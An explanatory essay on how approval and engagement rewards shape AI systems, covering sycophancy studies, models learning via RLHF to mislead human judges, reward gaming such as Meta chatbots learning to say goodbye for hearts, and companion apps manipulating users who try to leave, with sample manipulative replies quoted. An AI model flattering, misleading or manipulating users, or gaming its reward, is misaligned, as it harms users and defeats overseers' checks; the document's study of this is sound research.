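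A choice between two posts distinguishes approval from disapproval, and the simulated users couldn't reply or share, so a post gained nothing by infuriating them. Any hostility this reward teaches must therefore be hostility the audience approves of.

The table shows the results for text feedback. A model that had gained nothing from training would win 50 percent of its contests against its untrained version. The last two columns give the percentage of outputs with each fault, before and after training.

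| Task | Model | Contests won | Disinformation | Other fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | not tested | Misrepresentation: 0.9 → 1.3 |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | not tested | Misrepresentation: 2.3 → 2.6 |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7 → 7.2 | Populist rhetoric: 26.7 → 29.9 |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1 → 6.4 | Populist rhetoric: 23.0 → 25.0 |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7 → 4.8 | Encouraging unsafe acts: 1.6 → 1.9 |
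| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8 → 5.5 | Encouraging unsafe acts: 1.0 → 1.4 |

The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6 percent increase in disinformation on social media. This was Qwen's rise from 1.7 to 4.8 percent, or about three more posts in every hundred. Llama's disinformation fell by more than a quarter in the same task. For elections, the paper's summary reports a 4.9 percent gain in vote share alongside increases of 22.3 percent in disinformation and 12.5 percent in populist rhetoric. The vote gain came from Llama trained with text feedback, but the increases came from Qwen trained with the other method, which raised Qwen's vote share by only 2.4 points.

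El and Zou measured "disinformation" by having another model, GPT-4o, check whether each text contained numbers or other quantities missing from the source. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80. The check would miss an invented quotation, and would flag a correct figure that the model had learned elsewhere. It is a reasonable test of embellishment, but it covers only part of what people usually mean by disinformation.

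The check for populism flagged charged language such as "take back" or "fight for the people." In one campaign, the untrained model presented its candidate as a defender of the Constitution, while the trained model wrote that the candidate opposed "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution." The second version is more hostile, but it targets an opponent to win over the voter, much as human posters learn to express outrage that their own side will like.

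The rise in populism also replicated better than the rise in disinformation when El and Zou repeated the experiment with a different audience. The original simulated users had short biographies, some of which clearly describe film characters, including a girl from Kansas with a dog called Toto. The new profiles gave only age, sex, education level, income, and whether the user lived in an urban or rural area. With this audience, populist rhetoric rose by an average of 19 percent, but election disinformation did not change on average. Disinformation on social media rose by 77 percent for Qwen with text feedback and fell in the other three combinations of model and method.

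The simulated users also saw only the two posts, not the article, so they could not catch an invented number. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could draw on outside knowledge and penalize fabrications. Their test with people covered only sales pitches. Participants preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent, close to its success rate with the simulated customers. The statistical test treated all 925 choices as independent, although they came from 38 people judging the same 49 products, so the result is less certain than the published significance level suggests. The result shows that training against a simulated audience can make a model more persuasive to people, but not that people reward populism or fabricated news.

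Other evidence suggests that open hostility may do little to increase engagement from an audience of language models. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) studied a social network made up entirely of language-model agents. Agents that posted toxic content received somewhat more engagement overall than other agents. But 80 percent of the agents that posted toxic content got slightly more engagement on their non-toxic posts, so toxicity itself probably didn't attract the extra engagement. For the remaining 20 percent, toxic posts got far more engagement than non-toxic ones.

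### Changing real people's minds

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used real people on a much larger scale in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with statements about a political issue before and after discussing it with a chatbot that was trying to change their minds. The signal was the signed change in those ratings, so an argument that drove people away from the chatbot's position lowered it.

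The team trained a reward model on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how each reply would affect the person's opinion. At every turn the chatbot wrote at least twelve possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This method doesn't retrain the chatbot, but it shows what kind of replies the reward selects for. Choosing replies this way moved opinions by an extra 2.3 percentage points for the open models they tested, and by about 0.6 points for commercial models such as GPT-4.5. With the open models, the selected replies also contained about one more factual claim per conversation.

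Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight strategies for making a chatbot persuasive, and telling it to provide information worked best. Telling it to reframe the issue in moral terms worked less well than telling it to be as persuasive as possible. But after checking 466,769 claims, the researchers found that the methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. Participants apparently responded to the amount of evidence, and few people can check twenty claims during a nine-minute conversation.

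### Citations as a reward

Researchers now use citation counts as a training signal. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Scientific Judge to predict which of two papers has more citations from their titles, abstracts and publication dates. They used 720,341 pairs of papers from arXiv, a preprint server used mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science. The papers in each pair came from the same narrow field and about the same time. The most accurate version chose correctly 83 percent of the time, slightly more often than GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general-purpose model from OpenAI.

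Matching papers by field and date removes some well-known distortions. Older papers have had longer to collect citations, and some fields cite more than others. Matching also removes any difference between fields in how much researchers criticize each other's work. But it doesn't correct for one paper attracting far more criticism than another from the same field and month. Suppose one has 40 favorable citations and the other has 30 favorable and 30 negative ones. The training data would label the disputed paper as better, by 60 to 40, because the pairing rule uses only the totals.

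A different part of the rule makes this error rare. Tong and colleagues kept a pair only if the leading paper was ahead by at least eight citations and by at least 30 percent of its own total. Removing negative citations can reverse the order only if the leading paper loses more citations than its lead, so more than 30 percent of its citations would have to be negative. If each negative citation instead counted as minus one, it would lower the total by two, and the requirement would be more than 15 percent.

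Wakefield's vaccine paper would easily qualify, but negative citations probably mislabel very few pairs. Only 2.4 percent of citations in immunology are negative, and 83 percent of the training pairs come from physics, where there is no reason to expect a rate near 15 percent. Matching papers by field and date doesn't remove the effect of negative citations, but the required citation gap makes it almost harmless.

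Neither rule helps with a striking result that is wrong and that nobody disputes in print. Such a paper can beat a sound one from the same field by a wide margin, and the judge is given only the abstract, where an exaggerated finding may look like a discovery. Training on citations also made the most accurate judge better at predicting Altmetric scores, which measure attention from social media, news and similar sources. Its accuracy rose from 78 to 86 percent on these scores and from 77 to 89 percent on peer-review scores, so it had also learned something that reviewers value. But reviewers may also like striking results, and none of the tests checked whether a paper's findings were correct.

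Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge as the reward for a second model, Scientific Thinker, which reads a paper and proposes a follow-up study. The model wrote several proposals for each paper, the judge compared every pair of them, and a proposal's reward was its share of wins. Three other language models chose the trained model's proposals over the untrained model's 81.5 percent of the time. With a judge that had never trained on citations, the same procedure reached 73 percent, so most of the improvement didn't depend on citation data. Nobody has carried out the proposed studies, as Tong and colleagues acknowledge, so it is unknown whether the model has learned to suggest good research or only research that sounds important.

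### Provocation or exaggeration

None of these experiments showed that a model learned to provoke objections. When the reward is based on Reddit votes, simulated likes or measured changes of opinion, an objection counts against the model, so we wouldn't expect it to learn this. The Bluesky and citation rewards give credit for objections, but neither team measured whether the trained model's output attracted more of them. *RLNVR*'s warning about controversial content is a sensible inference from how engagement works, but nobody has yet tested it by training a model on reply counts and showing its posts to people who can reply.

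The researchers did measure exaggeration. Qwen added more unsupported numbers to its posts, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that more persuasive chatbots made less accurate claims. In the sales task, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description did not mention the material. These rewards could distinguish support from objection, but they still favored inaccurate text because the audience couldn't tell that it was inaccurate or didn't mind.

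There is less evidence that the models learned to please the person they are talking to by agreeing with them. In *KARMA*, sycophancy mostly fell. One explanation is that a Reddit comment gets most of its votes from onlookers, who may enjoy seeing someone contradicted, whereas a chatbot is usually rated by the person it would be contradicting.

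## Chatbots rewarded by their own users

Users can mark down answers they dislike, so provocation should stop raising a chatbot's reward. But their questions often include something they already believe, and correcting it may annoy them too.

### What a comparison rewards

Under the Bradley-Terry rule, the predicted result of a comparison depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*).

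Each time someone picks A over B, training raises A's score and lowers B's by the same amount. That amount is proportional to 1 − P, where P is the probability the reward model gave to A being picked, so surprising choices have more effect. If the scores were equal, 1 − P is 0.5. If the reward model had given A only a 12 percent chance, 1 − P is 0.88.

An objection therefore lowers an answer's score, which it never does to a citation count. Suppose a user asks whether the tap water is safe and the chatbot replies that only a fool would drink it. If 80 percent of raters prefer a plain answer, the insulting one scores 1.39 points lower, because σ(−1.39) is 0.2. Angry replies would have raised its score on a message board that counted them, but they add nothing to it here.

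The formula doesn't refer to truth, though. Suppose the water is safe, the user says it is poisoned, and raters choose between an answer that agrees and one that corrects the mistake. A share *k* of the raters know the facts and pick the correction. The rest pick the agreeable answer with probability *q*. The agreeable answer wins most of its comparisons if

(1 − *k*)*q* > 1/2.

When *q* is 0.7, this happens whenever fewer than about 29 percent of raters know the facts. At 20 percent, the false answer wins 56 percent of comparisons and leads by 0.24 points. The lead is small, but training keeps moving the language model toward whatever scores higher, so the model can learn sycophancy rather than provocation when people like a falsehood. The imaginary refund won under a net vote in the same way.

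If the uninformed raters have no preference (*q* = 0.5), the correction wins as long as any rater knows the facts. Sycophancy is rewarded only when raters lack the facts and lean toward agreement. How strongly they lean has to be measured.

### Early findings

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the chatbots often abandoned correct answers. One of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 percent of questions.

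To find out whether human preferences were partly responsible, the team had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from one of Anthropic's training datasets and checked which features predicted people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and the two conflict only when the user is wrong.

Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. This may be partly because it gives fuller answers higher scores, since the bare corrections gave no explanation and the persuasive answers were the best of 4,096 attempts. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the persuasive answers, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45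 percent of the time.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Human judges had three minutes to evaluate each answer and ten to evaluate each program. For one version of the question-answering model, the reward came from votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two chatbots' answers. After training, judges approved 9.4 percentage points more of that version's answers and 14.3 points more of the programs, though the share that was correct barely changed.

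The judges accepted 70 percent of the question-answering model's wrong answers after its training, compared with 47 percent before. The model had learned to pick out favorable evidence or invent it, though Wen and colleagues had not asked it to deceive. The judges were paid more for correct verdicts, so they had reason to look carefully. They might have caught more errors without a time limit, but ordinary users rarely spend even three minutes checking an answer.

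### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model too eager to please. OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that besides flattering people, the new version pleased them by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" and reinforcing negative emotions. The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. On Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

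The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check." It added that user feedback can favor agreeable answers, so it had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

This can happen without anyone making the old signal worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary reward scores a frank answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, and the ratings score the flattering answer 3 points higher. If the ratings get 10 percent of the weight, the frank answer leads by 0.9 − 0.3, or 0.6 points. If they get 30 percent, it trails by 0.2 points. The model's behavior reverses once the ratings get more than a quarter of the weight.

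Thumbs ratings are about as clearly positive or negative as a signal can be, so the update is good evidence that counting objections as negative doesn't prevent sycophancy. It is weaker evidence about how much the ratings mattered, because the same update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI did not publish a comparison with a model trained without the ratings. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

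The checks before release also relied on approval. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the users. It later described this as the wrong call. If a company trains a model to please users, it can learn little about whether the model has become sycophantic by asking users whether they are pleased.

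### Newer measurements

Many tests make it hard to distinguish sycophancy from agreeing with someone who is right. In October 2026, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, a team mostly at Meta, published a test in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that takes account of this. They wrote 3,298 messages in which a user makes a claim that is false, disputed or impossible to verify. They used a language model to judge whether each reply agreed when it should have corrected or qualified the claim. The judge matched the majority verdict of human graders on 92 percent of a sample.

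The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 percent to 47.88 percent across 14 models. These included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, which newer models have since replaced. A range this wide shows that training on human approval does not inevitably produce sycophancy. On average, models agreed inappropriately with 34 percent of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14 percent of those from users who seemed open to it.

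Other tests give much higher rates. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which users stated a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the answer is X." Seven families of models agreed 63.7 percent of the time on average. The two sets of tests used different models and different definitions of agreement, so the gap in rates doesn't show that sycophancy has fallen.

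Bhattacharjee and colleagues also used three collections of human choices to check whether people prefer agreement. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
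| HH-RLHF | Paid workers imagining they were the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement was weak, and the most common result was that both answers were equally agreeable. Much of the preference was for agreement with valid claims, where agreeing is the right response. This counts against the idea that people teach chatbots to flatter them because they like flattery. But a reward model trained on many valid claims could still learn that agreement in general scores well.

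The Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral and interpersonal claims is the exception. Those voters were judging replies to their own messages, and they preferred to hear that they were right about, for example, a quarrel with a friend. Annotators for Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to such claims. This is consistent with the idea that people reward a correction more readily when it corrects someone else, but the datasets differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't prove that being the user caused the difference.

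The team did not train a model on the three datasets, so none of this shows what one would learn from them. They did train a small model with an AI judge, instead of human raters, scoring answers by written criteria for 20 values such as supportiveness. Under the criteria for social harmony, the judge was supposed to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." The models trained to show these values agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 36.9 percent for those trained to show the opposite. The difference is small, particularly since the team had picked values likely to produce it. Twenty values chosen at random had effects in both directions. Replacing human raters with a model doesn't remove the problem if the model's instructions describe agreement as a virtue.

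### When raters disagree

Raters differ in what they want as well as in what they know. In its first statement about the GPT-4o update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that a single default personality could not suit them all. A reward model usually gives each answer one score, even when people disagree strongly about it.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what that score measures. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. Their main theorem is that a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry method on unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs will rank answers by their Borda count, which is the average chance that an answer beats another one. The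 name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points for their place on each ballot.

Suppose raters compare four answers to a political question. They all agree that one is good, one is dull and one is poor, in that order, but half of them rank the fourth, divisive answer first and the other half rank it last. The divisive answer therefore wins half of its comparisons with each of the others. The dull answer always beats the poor one, always loses to the good one, and wins half of its comparisons with the divisive one. Both win half of their comparisons overall, so the reward model gives them the same score, even though half the raters hate the divisive answer and nobody hates the dull one.

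This rewards controversy less than counting replies, which would put the divisive answer well ahead. But it also hides information that a developer might want. In one of Siththaranjan and colleagues' computer tests, everyone agreed on the value of some items, while others were worth a lot to half the raters and nothing to the rest. An item worth 1.8 to half the raters and 0 to the other half averages 0.9, but it has the same Borda count as an item worth only 0.4 to everybody. When they trained an ordinary reward model on comparisons of these items, its scores closely followed the Borda counts.

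They also describe an imaginary chatbot that advises students applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US government grant for students from poor families. Suppose the information is worth -1 point to the 80 percent of users who find it a nuisance and 20 points to everyone else. Including it is then worth 3.2 points per user on average. But comparisons record only which answer a person prefers, not how much it matters to them, so including the information loses 80 percent of comparisons and the chatbot learns to leave it out.

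Raters who understand the system can exploit it. Someone who loves the divisive answer can help it by ranking their second choice, the good answer, last. This is a known weakness of the Borda count in elections. Raters as well as models may therefore have a reason to game the score.

One remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Without data on which instructions each rater had followed, the new reward models detected much more disagreement in the combined data than in either half. On prompts designed to elicit harmful replies, a reward model that judged answers by the bottom of the predicted range preferred the harmful reply 13 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for an ordinary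 reward model. However, a wide range shows that people disagree but not who is right, and raters who share a misconception will produce a narrow range.

When users disagree about an issue, a chatbot can also please both sides by telling each user what they want to hear, provided the message reveals which side they are on. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The rate rose for all 14 models, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect. The profiles were invented, and the experiment doesn't show that divided raters taught the models to do this, but a chatbot rewarded by its own users has a clear incentive to do it.

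### Hearts and early goodbyes

Meta has trained a chatbot on approval from its users and published the side effects. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart, or "Love," reaction that people can give to replies from the Meta AI chatbot. The team trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which ones would get a heart.

Unlike a choice between two answers, hearts give objections no weight, because a reply without a heart counts as zero whether the user was furious or merely didn't bother to react. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so nearly all messages count as zero.

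Han and colleagues combined the predicted hearts with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, at three weights, and gave each resulting model to a random group of users.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

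The 28 percent increase amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The aggressive version, which produced this increase, scored about a sixth lower on helpfulness. Both versions trained on hearts also broke safety rules slightly more often than the baseline.

The increase in "bye" is a clear case of gaming. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average reply to get one. The models learned to end conversations. Both models asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the aggressive one sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user typing gibberish. When a user said hello partway through a conversation, one model replied that it had been nice chatting.

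Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and concluded that it was useful mainly for improving tone. The trained models became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. The published results don't include the models' accuracy, which may have suffered. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2026 *Nature* paper in which Lujain Ibrahim and others found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

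### Rewarding continued use

A heart reaction shows that a user liked a reply in the moment. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, reproduces a passage in which the company blamed a similar weakness for the model's sycophancy, admitting that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback." A company might therefore prefer to measure whether people keep using the chatbot, but that signal, like a reply count, doesn't distinguish positive reactions from negative ones, because people also keep typing when they are confused or want to tell the chatbot that it is wrong.

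Meta has used such a signal in training the characters that people can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of the underlying model, which they built between January 2024 and April 2025. Each round of training worked roughly like this:

1. Paid annotators compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one. The team trained a preference model on these choices, using the Bradley-Terry formula, and it supplied the main reward.
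2. Other models learned to predict what users would do after a reply. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, and another whether they would give a thumbs-up.
3. The chat model wrote several replies to real messages. The team ranked them mainly by the preference model's score, with the predictions of user behavior as additional scores, and trained the next version to imitate the best ones.
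4. Reinforcement learning then raised the preference model's score further.
5. The team gave the new version to a random group of users for a week and compared their use with that of people who still had the old one.

The main reward reflects disapproval as well as approval, because an annotator who finds a reply offensive can choose the other one. But in the prediction of continued conversation, a user who writes back "that's not what I said" within ten minutes counts the same as one who is enjoying the story.

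Of the eight versions released to the public, seven increased use. The largest gains were 8.8 percent in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4 percent in how much they used them. The exception was version 12, which reduced the amount of use by 2.9 percent. The preference model had rated it above its predecessor in 70.7 percent of comparisons based on users' conversations, an unusually high rate, but in only 43.7 percent of those based on internal testers' conversations. The chat model had evidently learned to write replies that scored well without appealing to people, as Goodhart's law predicts. Nie and colleagues afterward treated a win rate above 65 percent as a warning.

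They decided not to use the predictions of user behavior as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

- Users often skip the thumbs-up on a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the signal favors long answers over useful questions.
- People tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and good wishes, so the signal rewards flattery. Nie and colleagues compare this to the problem with ChatGPT.
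- Some kinds of conversation attract far more positive reactions than others, so a reward model can predict reactions from the topic without judging the reply.
- A reaction may reflect the user's mood from earlier in the conversation.

These are good reasons, and the hearts experiment supports the one about endings, but none of them concerns people who continue because they object to a reply. Nie and colleagues don't report how often that happened, so we don't know whether the prediction of continued conversation favored irritating replies. If it did, the damage would have been limited because the prediction played only a secondary role.

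An unsigned signal that is kept out of reinforcement learning can still affect other parts of the process. The team judged each version by how much people used it, whatever their reasons, so a version that kept people talking by annoying them would have counted as a success in the weekly test. The team also tracked many features of the replies, including emojis, preachiness and unnecessary refusals, and preachy replies became less common. The main measures they list don't include whether the characters' claims were true. Standard tests of knowledge and reasoning give a partial idea of this. By version 7, the last before the public release, the score on a broad knowledge test had fallen from 83.6 percent for the original model to 79.5, and on a hard mathematics test from 68.0 to 50.5.

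### Companions that won't say goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, and most earn more when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined what these chatbots do when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play a user who chats briefly and then says goodbye, and repeated this 200 times on each of six popular apps.

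On five of the apps, 37.4 percent of the replies used emotional manipulation. The rate was 59 percent on PolyBuzz, 57 on Talkie, 31 on Replika, 26.5 on Character.ai and 13.5 on Chai. Some replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, some hinted at a secret or a selfie, and some described the chatbot physically holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, which aims to improve users' well-being, produced no manipulative replies.

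The audit doesn't show why the chatbots behave this way. De Freitas and colleagues point to the apps' financial incentives, but they did not see how the companies trained their models. On several apps they talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and a clingy character may simply follow the description somebody wrote for it. Such characters may also become popular because they keep people talking, which would be selection by engagement without any training.

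The experiments that followed are more informative about what a chatbot would learn if it were rewarded for continued use. In one experiment, 1,161 people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The chatbot replied with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative messages taken from the audit. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further words | Further seconds |
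|---|---|---|---|
| Polite farewell | 0.23 | 2.5 | 16 |
| "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 17.4 | 98 |
| Grabs the user by the arm | 1.59 | 16.1 | 63 |
| Complains that the user didn't answer | 1.46 | 13.8 | 55 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 10.5 | 43 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 0.93 | 9.9 | 42 |

Every manipulative reply prolonged the conversation, and enjoyment explained none of the increase. In a statistical analysis of participants' reported feelings, anger partly explained the extra messages and words after all five manipulative replies, but not the extra time, which suggests short bursts of protest. One person asked the chatbot that had grabbed them, "Are you threatening me?" Participants described their feelings only after the chat, so some of the anger may have come from the extra exchanges instead of causing them.

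When a user objects to a chatbot's reply, the objection is another message, so a system that counts messages records more engagement. This is the closest parallel among chatbots to a paper that gains citations from its critics. Meta's prediction of whether a conversation would continue would have counted "Are you threatening me?" as a sign of a good reply.

Curiosity kept people writing more effectively than anger did. When the chatbot hinted that it had one more thing to say, people sent more than twice as many messages as when it grabbed their arm. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued, 50 for each manipulative reply. In these, 4 percent of the people who received the hint reacted negatively, compared with 33 percent of those the chatbot had grabbed. Across all five replies, 15 percent reacted negatively and 43 percent answered politely, while three-quarters repeated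 that they wanted to leave. Many people apparently kept writing because it felt rude not to. Rewarding a model for continued use would therefore encourage it to tease users more than to enrage them.

Provocative replies may also lose the company more users later. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 43 after the hint of one more thing, 46 after a neutral farewell, 70 after "I exist solely for you" and 74 after the grabbed arm. These are stated intentions about an imaginary app, and real users may be more forgiving. If the ratings are accurate, a company that also tracked cancellations would have good reason to remove the coercive replies, but no reason to remove the hints.

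## Repairs: reading objections and checking accuracy

A chatbot company that tracks cancellations as well as messages can learn whether people were glad to stay, which messages alone don't show. Citation counts need a similar correction. The oldest idea is to record why each author cited a paper, much as Shepard's Citations did for court decisions. Garfield's index left out these reasons, and software can now try to add them.

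### Labeling citations

scite, a commercial citation index, shows the sentences around each citation and uses machine learning to label the citation as supporting, contrasting or merely mentioning the cited work. Bakker, Theis-Mahon and Brown (2023), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of scite, a Smart Citation Index*, checked these labels on 324 references to retracted pharmacy papers. The references came from systematic reviews, articles that collect and assess all the studies on a question. scite had labels for only 98 of them, mostly because it lacked either the citation or the full text of the review. It called two of the 98 supporting and 96 mentioning. The three librarians judged 17 to be contrasting, and scite had caught none of those.

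The librarians counted a citation as supporting if the review used the retracted paper in its results without comment, and as contrasting if the review mentioned the retraction or raised concerns. This made the test hard, because a sentence such as "we included twelve trials" looks neutral in either case. Retracted papers are also a small and unusual group, but they are the papers readers would most want a warning about, and scite's labels gave no warning.

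Newer language models do better. *Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to label citations in papers from language-technology conferences, and compared its labels with the majority view of three people on 90 sentences. The people agreed with 67 percent of its "contrasting" labels, and it found 80 percent of the citations that they considered contrasting. However, the label covers rival methods and baselines (older methods that a new one tries to beat) as well as disputed findings. About 19 percent of the citations in these papers counted as contrasting, far above any estimate of how often scientists refute each other. An evaluator that subtracted such citations would take credit away from a method because other papers used it as a baseline.

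Bezerra and Amancio (2026), in *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?*, tested eight freely available language models on two standard collections of citations. They scored the models by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of each category's citations that it finds, averaged over the categories. The best prompts scored 0.62 on one collection and 0.76 on the other, while smaller, specialized models that they trained on labeled examples scored 0.70 and 0.85. A high score would not show that a model can recognize a refutation, because neither collection has a category for it. One sorts citations into background, method and result, and the nearest category in the other is "comparison or contrast."

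### Why rare objections are hard to count

Even an accurate classifier has trouble with something as rare as a negative citation. Suppose 2.4 percent of citations are negative, as in immunology, and a classifier catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the rest. Out of 10,000 citations, it would produce these results:

| | Negative | Not negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 216 | 488 | 704 |
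| Not flagged | 24 | 9,272 | 9,296 |
| Total | 240 | 9,760 | 10,000 |

Only 216 of the 704 flags, about 31 percent, are right. An evaluator who subtracted every flagged citation would remove nearly three times as many citations as were negative, mostly from papers that nobody had criticized. For half the flags to be right, the classifier could wrongly flag at most about 2.2 percent of the citations that aren't negative, and for 90 percent to be right, at most about 0.25 percent.

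*The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) describes a real case of this problem. The study used software to distinguish papers that had adopted an AI model from those that had only cited it, and estimated that a 5 percent rate of false positives would inflate the count of adoptions by about 54 percent. It notes that one misread sentence is enough to misclassify a paper, while the software overlooks an adoption only if it misses every relevant sentence. If an article mentions another ten times without criticism, and each mention has an independent 5 percent chance of being wrongly flagged as criticism, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one will be.

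On Wakefield's vaccine paper, roughly 98 percent of the same imaginary classifier's flags would be right, because about 73 percent of the works that cite the paper are negative about it. The classifier is therefore most reliable for notorious papers, but hardly anyone needs software to know that those papers are cited critically.

For ordinary papers, flagging passages is more useful as a guide for readers than as a score. Someone who wants to know whether anyone has disputed a finding could read the 704 flagged passages instead of all 10,000 and find nine-tenths of the objections. This is close to what Garfield wanted from an index. Flagging doesn't produce a number that a hiring committee could use without reading anything.

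If committees used such a number, scientists would have a reason to influence the labels. An author could ask friends for favorably worded citations, and a rival could add a critical sentence to an unrelated paper. Some wording may also change unintentionally. Liu and colleagues removed citation sentences from published papers and had six language models fill the gaps. Where the original sentence was contrasting, the replacement was contrasting only 35 to 51 percent of the time. In one case, the original said that language models fail at a certain kind of social reasoning, while the replacement cited a different paper and said that they can show signs of such reasoning.

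The models weren't given the point the author had meant to make, so this does not show how they edit an existing criticism when a scientist asks them to polish it. But if scientists let a model draft their survey of earlier work, the survey may contain fewer objections for any classifier to find.

### Making objections cost something

Where people can vote, a site can identify objections without interpreting what people write. It can give those objections a negative weight, as a net vote does and as X does with "not interested." This removes the reward for provocation but gives organized groups a new way to game the signal.

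The accurate post about the water tests had 40 supporters and 10 objectors among its 1,000 readers. If 31 people from the same chat group vote it down, its net vote falls from 30 to −1, whereas a plain count of responses would rise from 50 to 81. Switching from a count to a net vote therefore removes the reward for attracting opponents but creates one for organizing opponents against someone else. A feed that predicts each reader's response separately is harder to attack this way.

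Hacker News, a site where people vote on links and discuss them, ranks a post lower when its comments suggest an argument. Ken Shirriff's analysis of the ranking, *How ranking works* (2013), found that the site heavily penalized posts with "too many" comments as "controversial," and that in the published code the rule could apply only to posts with more than 20 comments. *Tell HN*, a user's post about the rule, says it compares the number of comments with the number of votes. The reasoning is that two people in a quarrel can each write dozens of comments but can vote for the link only once, so a thread with more comments than votes is probably a fight that few others care about.

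Shirriff calculated that a penalty factor of 0.4 has the same effect as counting each vote as about 0.3 of a vote, so a link with 100 votes would rank like one with about 30. According to Hackaday's *How Hacker News Page Rankings Really Work* (2013), Shirriff's own article on the penalties received one and dropped off the front page.

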